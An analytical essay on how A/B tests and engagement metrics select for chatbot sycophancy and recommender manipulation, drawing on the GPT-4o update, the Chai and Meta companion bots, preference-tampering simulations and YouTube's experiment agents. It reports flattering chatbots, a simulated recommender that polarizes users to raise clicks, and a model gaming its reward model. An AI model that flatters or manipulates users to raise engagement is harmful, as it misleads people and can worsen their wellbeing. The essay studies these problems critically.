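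Companies compare chatbot versions by users' ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the product. Each of these measures can reward something other than a better answer. People often like to hear that they are right, so ratings can favour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. People who feel attached to a chatbot come back to it, so a company that selects for daily return may favour a chatbot with a confiding manner, whether or not this benefits users.

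Conversation length is even easier to inflate. Suppose a quarter of users stop after each reply, so that the average conversation has four replies. If the chatbot starts ending every reply with a question and only a fifth stop each time, the average rises to five, a 25% increase with no improvement in the answers.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI updated it several times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers first train a model on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, with reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. Teams often test small adjustments separately before combining them into one model.

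The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests of each change could not have revealed this combined effect.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers trained many candidate models with slightly different recipes and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

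OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model, in what it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. According to a member of that team, it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI's account is milder. It says some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI followed the metrics and released the model. The offline evaluations looked good, users in the test liked the model, and the launch process included no test for sycophancy.

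The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising absurd business ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a harmful trait spreads because organisms inherit it together with a useful one. Something similar can happen with chatbots because companies accept or reject a whole model at launch, so they can release a more flattering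 model because it is better at mathematics.

### How much was training, and how much was the launch decision?

Training on user feedback can explain the flattery without the A/B test. The new signal rewarded individual replies that people liked, and people like being flattered. The launch decision came afterwards, and on the most cautious reading it only let through the flattery that training had already produced.

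The A/B test selected for flattery if the losing candidates were less sycophantic than HH. If they were equally sycophantic, the test had no influence on how much ChatGPT flattered people. OpenAI has not published that comparison. Engineers later found that HH's training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Since the candidates were trained differently, HH may well have been the most flattering of them, though this is a guess.

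The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because it used much the same feedback as the training. If thumbs-up ratings reward flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more and then get more thumbs-up in the test. Daily return could have been an independent check, but it also went up.

Selection had probably entered earlier, through the choice of training method. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the replies people preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people liked them far more than expected, and the number of daily users jumped, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.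 Because of this success, engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

Here the inner loop trained the model on people's preferences, and in the outer loop the company kept the training method because usage rose. The inner loop had far more feedback to learn from, with millions of comparisons a day, while the April test compared only a handful of candidates. Training therefore seems to explain most of the flattery, and the rise in usage seems to be part of why that kind of training persisted.

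### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, as the most vocal users did within days, but not if satisfaction were measured by whether people came back, since some used a sycophantic ChatGPT for hours every day. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI disputes how far chatbots cause such crises, and individual cases can't settle that. But someone who spends all day in a delusional conversation would score very highly on a retention metric.

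OpenAI went further in its second explanation, saying it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and, in some cases, to try models on volunteers first. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

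Such an evaluation also has to cover the kinds of conversation where sycophancy is most common. Anthropic's chatbot Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to company figures quoted in May 2026 by Willison, who writes a blog about AI. The rate was 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. A guardrail on the average rate could therefore pass a model that often flatters people in the conversations where they may be most vulnerable.

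OpenAI did accept some loss of appeal. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and handled signs of mental illness better. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had limited the influence of these signals in training and that it balances them against expert review. The company could now veto a model for sycophancy, but it also had a target for increasing use, and it hasn't published a case that shows which prevails when they conflict.

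### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

Companies that offer chatbots for companionship or entertainment have been more open about optimizing for engagement. An early example is Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes adding a small model that predicts how a user will react to a reply, while leaving the chatbot itself unchanged. The chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the one the model scored highest.

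The team tried three prediction targets and compared each with the plain chatbot over 30 days, using a separate group of new users for each.

| What the added model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

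The three models and a company's choice among them can form an unusually clear case of an inner and an outer loop. The models are nearly myopic because they predict only what the user does right after a reply, but a company that picks the winner by day-30 retention chooses among them by a long-term outcome.

The best target depends on the metric. Targeting whether the user continues lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought back twice as many additional users, which gives some support to the view that selecting for retention favors quality. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether returning made users better off. Their paper also has placeholders where some numbers should be, and its headline figures, up to 70% longer conversations and 30% higher retention, come from different tests.

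*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar mismatch between conversation length and return for Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, where users with the longest conversations had fewer of them. This is a correlation across users, so it doesn't show that a long conversation makes someone less likely to return.

Meta has since done similar work on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human annotators judged which replies were more engaging, a reward model learned to predict their judgments, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Each training step optimized a single reply. For some of the training examples, the team also used predictions of whether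 the user would write again within ten minutes.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each of eight new models with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and up to 19.4% in depth (how heavily active users used them). By comparison, Pinterest's ranking change raised successful sessions by 0.16%. Selection can change a product faster when versions differ this much, although a week is too short to tell how much of the gain came from novelty.

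Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous model's 70.7% of the time, but depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to raise its reward score in ways that didn't work on people, and it also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues afterwards tried to keep this win rate below 65%. Live testing exposed a fault in the training, but it corrected the chatbot towards engagement because the test measured engagement.

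Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became rarer. The chatbot also refused fewer harmless requests and followed its character descriptions better, so people had ordinary reasons to talk to it more. Meta ran safety checks before releasing each model, but the paper's main response metrics do not include flattery or emotional dependence. The rise in positive tone could be friendliness, flattery or both.

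These models also inherit more from one another than most recommenders do. Meta began each round of training from the same base model, but it took new training examples from conversations with the version then in use and from replies that its candidate models generated. A habit that the reward model scores highly can pass to the next generation through those examples, even though the weights don't. And when a company launches a chatbot, users get the same weights that won the test, including any accidental quirks from training.

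### Is a launch rule a kind of reinforcement learning?

A rule that launches a new model only if it raises retention looks much like a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let $\theta_t$ be the current model and $\Delta_t$ the change that a candidate would make to it. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + R_t\,\Delta_t,$$

where $R_t$ is 1 if the candidate passes the test and 0 if it fails. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, a program tries an action and then changes its weights in proportion to the reward. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, the program updates after a success and does nothing after a failure, which gives the same formula.

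The formulas differ in where $\Delta_t$ comes from. In REINFORCE, the change makes the successful action more likely, so the reward determines which direction the model moves. In a launch decision, engineers have already made the change, perhaps to improve coding, and the test only determines whether they keep it. If the changes were random, the process would be closer to evolution. Each yes-or-no decision also provides at most one bit of information. Launch decisions resemble REINFORCE more closely when engineers train the candidates on user feedback, as they did with HH, because their changes then already point towards what users reward.

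Launch tests may matter more as companies run more of them. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and put Statsig's founder in charge of engineering for ChatGPT and other products.

Developers could test directly whether a chatbot tries to keep users by means other than helping them. They could ask a question that one reply answers fully and count how often the chatbot adds a needless follow-up. They could ask a question it can't answer and check whether it says so, since a user who hears "I don't know" may try a competitor. They could also simulate a user who needs a paid feature that a rival offers for free, or one who has begun to treat the chatbot as a partner.

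Some effects could be less direct. A tutor that teaches less in each lesson gives the student a reason to return, and a coding assistant might recommend its own maker's models when others would be cheaper. DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative chatbot behaviour, has a category for user retention, but it doesn't cover most of these effects.

To find out whether selection was responsible, a company would have to run the tests on every candidate in its A/B tests, including those it rejected, and check whether the winners tend to do worse than the losers. A score for the launched model alone would not show this. Scores for all the April 2025 candidates would show whether the A/B test had favoured flattery.

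### Two weeks without AI assistants

Even a chatbot that passed all these tests could affect people in ways that retention doesn't measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ChatGPT users and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked the common services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The longer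 break also led participants to see more people in person, but had no detectable effect on how long they worked.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have asked AI for. A retention test counts each such question to ChatGPT as a visit but doesn't record the conversation it replaced. A version that replaced more of these conversations would therefore look better in the test.

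The result is fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and the main result has a p-value of 0.03. About 14% of the long-break group and 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey. Of those in the long-break group who stayed, 81% fully complied. The participants were volunteers willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and they knew which group they were in. Their general well-being and emotional state did not measurably change.

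The study also doesn't show that A/B testing makes chatbots more isolating. It compared having AI assistants with having none, while a launch decision compares two versions of the same assistant. An honest and useful assistant could reduce contact between people because asking it is easier than asking a colleague. People who spent more time using AI each day also didn't benefit more from the break, although people who had had an account for longer did. So a version that raises daily use would not necessarily make people lonelier.

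A company could test this by giving people either the winner or the loser of an A/B test for several months, then surveying both groups about loneliness. If the versions differed by 0.01 standard deviations, a tenth of what Zhao and colleagues found, the $16/d^2$ rule gives about 160,000 survey answers per arm. Most academic studies are far smaller, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many.

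## Is selection by people a substitute for reinforcement learning?

The best-known argument that recommender systems manipulate people is about algorithms that learn to do it themselves. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks if it changes people to be more predictable, instead of only showing them what they like. The platform can then show them things they are likely to click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards extremes. According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in the BBC's Reith Lectures that such algorithms are already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

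The argument needs a long-horizon learner, because a myopic one gets no reward for losing clicks today to gain more next month.

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that an algorithm could in principle change people to make them more predictable, but doubts that this was happening. Changing people is hard, so the gain from making them predictable is probably small compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. Another forum contributor gave a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political posts, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows more of them, and people become more extreme as a side effect. The feed would look the same under either explanation, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the algorithm would show as much extreme content if that content had no effect on people's views.

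### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a similar question to define tampering. A recommender has an incentive to tamper if its choices can raise its reward by changing the user's interests. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

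They tested this with a simulated recommender that shows one user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. A Q-learning program received a reward for each click, and its only inputs were the posts it had shown and the user's clicks.

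With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the visit finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not respond to this treatment, so the program showed them what they liked. It also used the strategy on types of user that were not in the training data.

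A rough calculation shows why this takes a long horizon. For the strongly left-wing user, each right-wing post lowers expected clicks by 0.3, so showing them for a quarter of the visit loses about 2.25 clicks. To make up for that loss, the click probability has to rise by more than 0.15 over the last 15 posts. It can rise by 0.35 before reaching the limit of 0.75, so the strategy can gain up to three clicks per visit. A myopic learner wouldn't find this strategy, because each right-wing post lowers expected clicks at the time it is shown.

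Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has the best click rate, and it earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the program kept learning to tamper even though a mostly harmless policy was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a company could forbid tampering without losing much reward.

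The result depends on the assumption that opposing views polarize people. An experiment on social media users by Bail and colleagues supports this assumption, but other evidence is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans also describe their simulation as highly abstracted.

### Two more simulations

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compares long-horizon and myopic recommenders directly. Its simulated users choose more consistently when they have certain preferences, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers measured engagement in the usual way, then rescored the same choices by the preferences each user had at the start and, separately, by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

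| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender, but users ended up choosing things that would have had slightly negative value to them at the start. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty, which takes the other two scores into account during training, reduced the shift.

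A company that A/B tested all four versions and chose by engagement would launch the unpenalized reinforcement learner, which does worst on the other two measures. If it had only the two myopic versions, it would launch the one with the penalty, which is better on all three measures. How much harm selection does therefore depends on which versions are available. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would be rewarded for shifting preferences, so the table doesn't show how common such settings are.

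In the other simulation, manipulation was not worthwhile. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, simulates a designer who wants to change users' politics. In the model, posts close to a user's views attract the user, distant posts repel them, and users who see too little that interests them may leave.

| Program | What earns a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
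|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | – | 0.61 | 20% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Any click | 0.60 | 15% |
| Polarizing learner | Clicks on far-left or far-right posts | 0.59 | 18% |
| Depolarizing learner | Clicks on moderate posts | 0.51 | 23% |

The polarizing learner showed some people posts they agreed with until they were engaged, then showed them extreme ones. Users who stayed ended up near the two extremes, while about half of the centrists left. The ordinary learner changed people's beliefs only a little, though it also had a long horizon. In Sparr's model, the probability of a click depends on how close a post is to the user's views, so an extremist is no more valuable than a moderate, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarized users click more.

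An A/B test that counted clicks and departures would therefore reject Sparr's polarizing learner, if it had enough users to detect the difference. If a learner and a launch committee use the same measure of success over the same period, they have the same incentive to change users, but one may be much better than the other at finding ways to do it.

### Where the long horizon comes from

Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, as Carroll and colleagues note, although reinforcement learning is becoming more common. Facebook had experimented with it for notifications by 2018. But most of the models behind the feeds Russell was worried about were probably not trained to give up a click today for two clicks next month, so a critic can accept the simulations and still deny that they explain those feeds.

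A company that compares click predictors by next month's return visits can select for long-term effects, even if each predictor is trained only to predict immediate clicks. Simulations by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among myopic learners can have this effect.

The definition of user tampering also fits companies. In the earlier example of two app designs, the company would not have chosen B if B's notifications had not formed a habit. The company therefore exploits a change in its users, even though its click predictor does not.

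Google's method of reassigning users every day comes close to measuring what would happen without such changes. A company could use both this method and an ordinary long test on a sample of its launches and count how often the winner differs. No company seems to have published such a count.

### What each process can learn

The two processes differ in more than the horizon.

| | Reinforcement learning | Selection by A/B tests |
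|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Set by the discount factor, often short in practice | Length of the test, or longer with a surrogate index |
| Candidates | New actions at every step | 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year on large platforms |
| Feedback | A reward after each step or visit | At most one bit per launch decision |
| Credit | Tries to link rewards to single actions | Goes to the whole version |
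| Adaptation | Can choose differently for each user | One version for everyone, though it may contain a model that personalizes |
| Noise | Large for each user, averaged over many steps | Averaged over an arm, but winners are partly lucky |
| Foresight | Whatever the program has learned from data | Whatever the people proposing versions know |

A/B testing often has a longer horizon than reinforcement learning. A two-month test counts a return visit at the end without discounting it. In reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. If each step is a post and someone sees 100 posts a day, a return visit two months later is 6,000 steps away and counts for practically nothing. The discount factor would have to be about 0.99988 to give that visit half the weight of an immediate reward.

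Reinforcement learning has an advantage over selection by people in assigning credit, which means working out which actions caused a result. Suppose a new ranking formula changes 1,000 recommendations for each user during a test. The test shows the combined effect of those changes, but not whether, say, the 40 posts shown late at night caused it. A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates which changes mattered, and if its estimates are right, it can keep those 40 and drop the rest.

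Reinforcement learning often can't trace slow effects to single actions. *PrefRec* (2022) describes attributing long-term engagement to single steps as very hard, and proposes learning the reward from human preferences instead. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If one action brings users back with a probability of 50.0% and another with 50.1%, observing whether one person returns gives less than a millionth of a bit about which action is better, so a learner needs about 1.4 million such observations to collect one bit. The usual rule of thumb for A/B tests gives four million people per arm to detect this difference. Reinforcement learning and A/B testing face the same noise, so a steady supply of rewards helps a learner much less with retention than with clicks, where differences between actions are large and show up at once.

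### How much information a year of testing provides

A launch decision carries its maximum of one bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If a company launches a fraction $p$ of the versions it tests, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If 10% of tests lead to a launch, each launch decision carries 3.32 bits of information and each rejection, being more common, carries 0.15. The average is 0.47 bits per decision, so a company that runs 10,000 tests a year gets at most about 4,700 bits from its launch decisions. That is enough to set 470 parameters at 10 bits each, while a large neural network has millions or billions of parameters.

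Noise reduces this further. Suppose the true effects of the versions follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the measurement errors follow another of the same width. Only about 0.14 of the 0.47 bits then concern the true effects, which leaves roughly 1,400 bits a year. The expected true gain from a version with a measured gain $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,m = \frac{m}{2},$$

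where $\sigma_\tau$ is the spread of the true effects and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the errors. The company should expect half the gain it measured. Among versions that only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twelve actually lowers the metric.

Another way to judge the strength of selection is to ask how far it moves the distribution of versions. Imagine that a company draws two versions from the same pool and keeps the better one. Rank every version in the pool by its score, from $u=0$ for the worst to $u=1$ for the best. Before selection all ranks are equally likely, and afterwards their density is $2u$. The distance between the two distributions, in the standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

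$$\int_0^1 2u\,\ln(2u)\,du = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two variants is on average 0.56 standard deviations above a random draw. Keeping the best of 20 raises this to 1.87 standard deviations and increases the KL divergence from the unselected distribution to 2.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These figures assume perfect measurement, and noise makes both smaller for the true effects.

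Small steps still add up when each winner becomes the base for the next test. Fifty true gains of 0.05% compound to

$$1.0005^{50} \approx 1.025,$$

or 2.5%. If 0.05% is only the measured gain and the noise is as large as in the example above, the expected total is about 1.3%. A thousand true gains of this size would add 65%. But if each of Google's 4,781 search launches in 2023 had truly raised the same metric by 0.05%, that metric would have grown elevenfold in one year. Most launches must therefore have smaller effects, affect other metrics, or overlap with one another.

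### Why bits do not settle the matter

The bits limit how much a company can learn from its launch decisions, but not how much knowledge goes into the versions it tests.

After its opening phase, the tampering strategy for a left-wing user consists roughly of seven right-wing posts followed by fifteen left-wing ones. A process that picked each source at random from three options would produce this exact series about once in 31 billion attempts ($3^{22}$). A company running 100,000 tests a year would need about 300,000 years to reach it that way. An engineer who had read that opposing views polarize people could write it down in an afternoon, and a single test might then be enough to launch it.

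Blind search has a slightly better chance than this calculation suggests, because a series with only two or three opposing posts may earn a little more than one with none. Selection could then approach the full strategy gradually, but only if each step produced a gain large enough to measure.

Engineers guide their search with what they know about competitors' products, past tests and the psychology of habits. Many dark patterns, for example, began as retail tricks. One well-chosen design like this can matter more than thousands of random changes. Foresight can also protect users, because engineers can recognize that a design is manipulative and decline to build it.

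A few settings can have a large effect if they control a powerful system. Changing the weight given to replies in a ranking formula takes only a few bits of information, but it alters billions of recommendations. Companies can also have a program learn these settings. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a method that treats the weights in a ranking score as actions and learns which ones maximize a north-star metric, such as long-term retention or growth. The underlying models can still predict only immediate responses, such as clicks and shares, while a program instead of a committee chooses how to combine their predictions.

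### Testing as an adequate substitute

One position is that testing does in practice what reinforcement learning would do. Many of the designs people complain about, such as nagging notifications, clickbait and flattering chatbots, are simple and work on a large share of users. A company can find them without a separate plan for each person if it has a few versions to test, a metric that rises with return visits, and enough time. The large platforms have all three.

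*How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* supports a modest form of this view. It argues that studying reinforcement learning may make it easier to diagnose the long-term effects of tools that interact with people, because supervised learning treats each prediction as a separate event. An engineer may train a model to predict single clicks, but once the model is in use, its output affects the people who produce its next data.

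If this position is right, much of Russell's argument still holds. A company that optimizes for engagement will tend to change its users when doing so increases engagement, and using only click predictors doesn't rule this out. Russell's prediction about the direction of the change is less certain, because a company that selects for retention has a reason to make people politically extreme only if extremists come back more often or do something else the company values.

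### Testing as too weak

The opposing view is that the tampering learner did things launch decisions could never produce. It inferred a person's politics from a few clicks, chose a strategy to match, and accepted losses for a quarter of the visit to gain more later. Launch decisions provide 4,700 bits a year, or about 0.00005 bits per person across 100 million users, so they can teach a company practically nothing about any individual.

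This is true of the launch decisions alone, but the product also contains models that personalize. A notification model can learn when each person is most likely to respond, and the company can then test whether using the model raises retention. Because the model adapts to each person and the test measures longer-term effects, together they can produce an influence that is both lasting and specific to the user, even if neither could alone.

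This combination still doesn't trade a loss now for a later gain from the same person. A myopic notification model won't hold back messages for a week to make the next one more effective unless an engineer has built in such a pause. Carroll and colleagues similarly argued in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a recommender can't make someone addicted in one step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try to.

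On this view, Russell's argument still holds as a warning about systems that companies are beginning to use, but it doesn't explain feeds built on click prediction. The simpler account is enough for those feeds, since people click on extreme posts and the algorithm shows them more. According to the same 2023 paper, companies originally moved to long-term metrics and reinforcement learning partly to reduce clickbait. The move may reduce clickbait but also allow slower forms of influence that are harder to detect. If so, myopic training would be worth keeping as a safeguard against the most elaborate strategies, although it doesn't stop a company from selecting crude ones.

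These two positions are fairly easy to reconcile because they concern different kinds of influence. Testing seems strong enough to find a habit-forming notification schedule but far too weak to find a thirty-step plan to influence one voter. Nobody knows which kind of influence does more harm, because no published measurement from a live platform separates either one from ordinary changes in what people like.

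### The organization as the manipulator

A third position is that testing can lead to manipulation, but that the manipulator is then the company, not its software. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, described it this way in a talk reported in *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022). She said the company had not set out to give extreme ideas the most reach, but "made a whole bunch of individual choices for business reasons".

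A reinforcement learner can find a strategy that nobody at the company knows about. In A/B testing, people choose the metric, see the result and approve the launch, and they can ask why a version won before they release it to everyone. This process can still lead to manipulation that nobody planned, but the company chose each step that led to it.

This position is compatible with Russell's conclusion about harm and with the claim that harm can arise without a plan, but not with the idea that the algorithm itself outwits people. It also implies a different remedy. Making the learner safe would not be enough, because a company could keep selecting manipulative combinations of harmless click predictors. The company would have to change what it measures and what it allows to launch.

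Responsibility is harder to assign within the company. The engineer who proposed a version may have only wanted to make it faster. The analyst reported the numbers correctly, the committee followed its rules, and the executives who chose the metric never saw the design. Each can truthfully say they didn't intend to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems' behavior is hard to predict. This applies at least as strongly to A/B testing, where people approve each step.

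It seems fair to judge people by what they could have found out and how easily. A side effect that nobody could have foreseen is excusable in a first test. But a large, unexplained rise in retention is a reason to investigate, and the company can survey users, interview some of those whose habits changed most, or check whether the new version still does better when different people get it each day. Not investigating becomes harder to excuse as the unexplained gain gets larger and the checks get easier.

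A company with good intentions still has this duty. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, even a company that cares only about its users' happiness can misjudge it. We might blame such a company less, but it would have just as much reason to look for evidence other than users' behaviour.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Russell gives researchers the benefit of the doubt about whether they meant their algorithms to affect people in this way, but says there is pressure to leave an algorithm alone when it earns a lot of money. Researchers may know about the effect but lack the authority to change it, in which case most of the responsibility falls on the executives who set the targets and could accept a loss of revenue.

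A company can't escape this by replacing its launch meetings with a reinforcement learner, because it would still choose the reward, put the learner in front of users and decide whether to keep it. It would know less about how the product influences people, but it would have accepted that when it chose the method.

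## What changes when AI agents propose and run the experiments?

In most of the cases so far, people thought of the new versions, ran the tests and decided what to launch. In 2026, YouTube, Meta, Kuaishou and NetEase described systems that give much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, start training jobs and read the results. People at these companies still set the goal, but they no longer think of most of the new versions. At some companies, people hardly look at a new version until its live results are in.

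### YouTube's two agents

Wang and colleagues divide the work at YouTube between an offline agent and an online agent, both built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An engineer gives the offline agent a research idea. After that, it starts a new round every day and runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished ones. Each proposal is a small change, usually about ten lines, to the code that defines the ranking model, with a short explanation of why it might help.

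The offline agent works in three roles, because an agent that had to read the whole codebase began to make things up. In the first role, it changes the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training. In the second, it changes the architecture, or how the parts of the network connect. In both roles, it scores each candidate by its prediction error on logged data. In the third, it rewrites the reward.

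The online agent runs once a day. It picks the candidates it predicts will do best with real users, trains them, assigns them live traffic and collects the results. It also ends experiments that have dropped out of the top group. Both agents use a shared journal of past configurations, with their offline scores and any live results. This helps the offline agent avoid changes that looked good on logged data but failed with users. Engineers come back at the end to review the live metrics.

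The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers working by hand. Four of the seven changes on the main surface, YouTube's watch page, significantly raised the YouTube-level metric.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Watch-page metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| New network design | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| New reward | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Retuned reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

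On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric, and 73% on the watch-page metric. If agents and engineers were equally good, we would expect about 50%, so the agents' launches seem somewhat better. But the comparison covers only changes that reached launch, so it doesn't show how many of the agents' experiments failed.

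The language models cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computers that train and serve the ranking models, which can cost far more. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a similar project at Meta that used about 360,000 GPU-hours in a month.

### An agent that rewrites the reward

YouTube's ranker is not a click predictor. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe an earlier version, which takes predictions of short-term behaviour as inputs and learns from them by reinforcement learning. It sorts videos by

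$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{click}}(v)}{p_{\text{click}}(v)+p_{\text{leave}}(v)}\,\bigl(R_{\text{click}}(v)-R_{\text{leave}}\bigr).$$

Here $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$ are the probabilities that a person looking at the video clicks it or leaves the page. $R_{\text{click}}$ is the ranker's estimate of total future reward after a click, and $R_{\text{leave}}$ is its estimate if the person leaves. $R_{\text{leave}}$ isn't zero, because someone who leaves this page may come back through the home page or a search.

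In an invented example, video A has a click probability of 0.10, a leaving probability of 0.05 and a gain in future reward of 6, which gives it a score of 4.0. Video B has click and leaving probabilities of 0.06 each and a gain of 9, which gives it a score of 4.5. B is therefore ranked first, although fewer people will click it, whereas ranking by click probability alone would put A first.

The agents at YouTube are therefore running tests around a ranker that already optimizes for later reward, even when that means fewer clicks now. The agent in the reward role changes what counts as reward.

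The offline agent begins by searching user logs for patterns. Wang and colleagues give the example that shared videos have higher watch time. The agent then writes a new definition of the reward and trains the ranker on it. It can't compare definitions by prediction error, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that combines clicks with satisfaction. Instead, it checks how well the ranker's scores match some other behaviour, which could be long watch time, retention or repeat viewing. The online agent then decides which of these candidates get live traffic.

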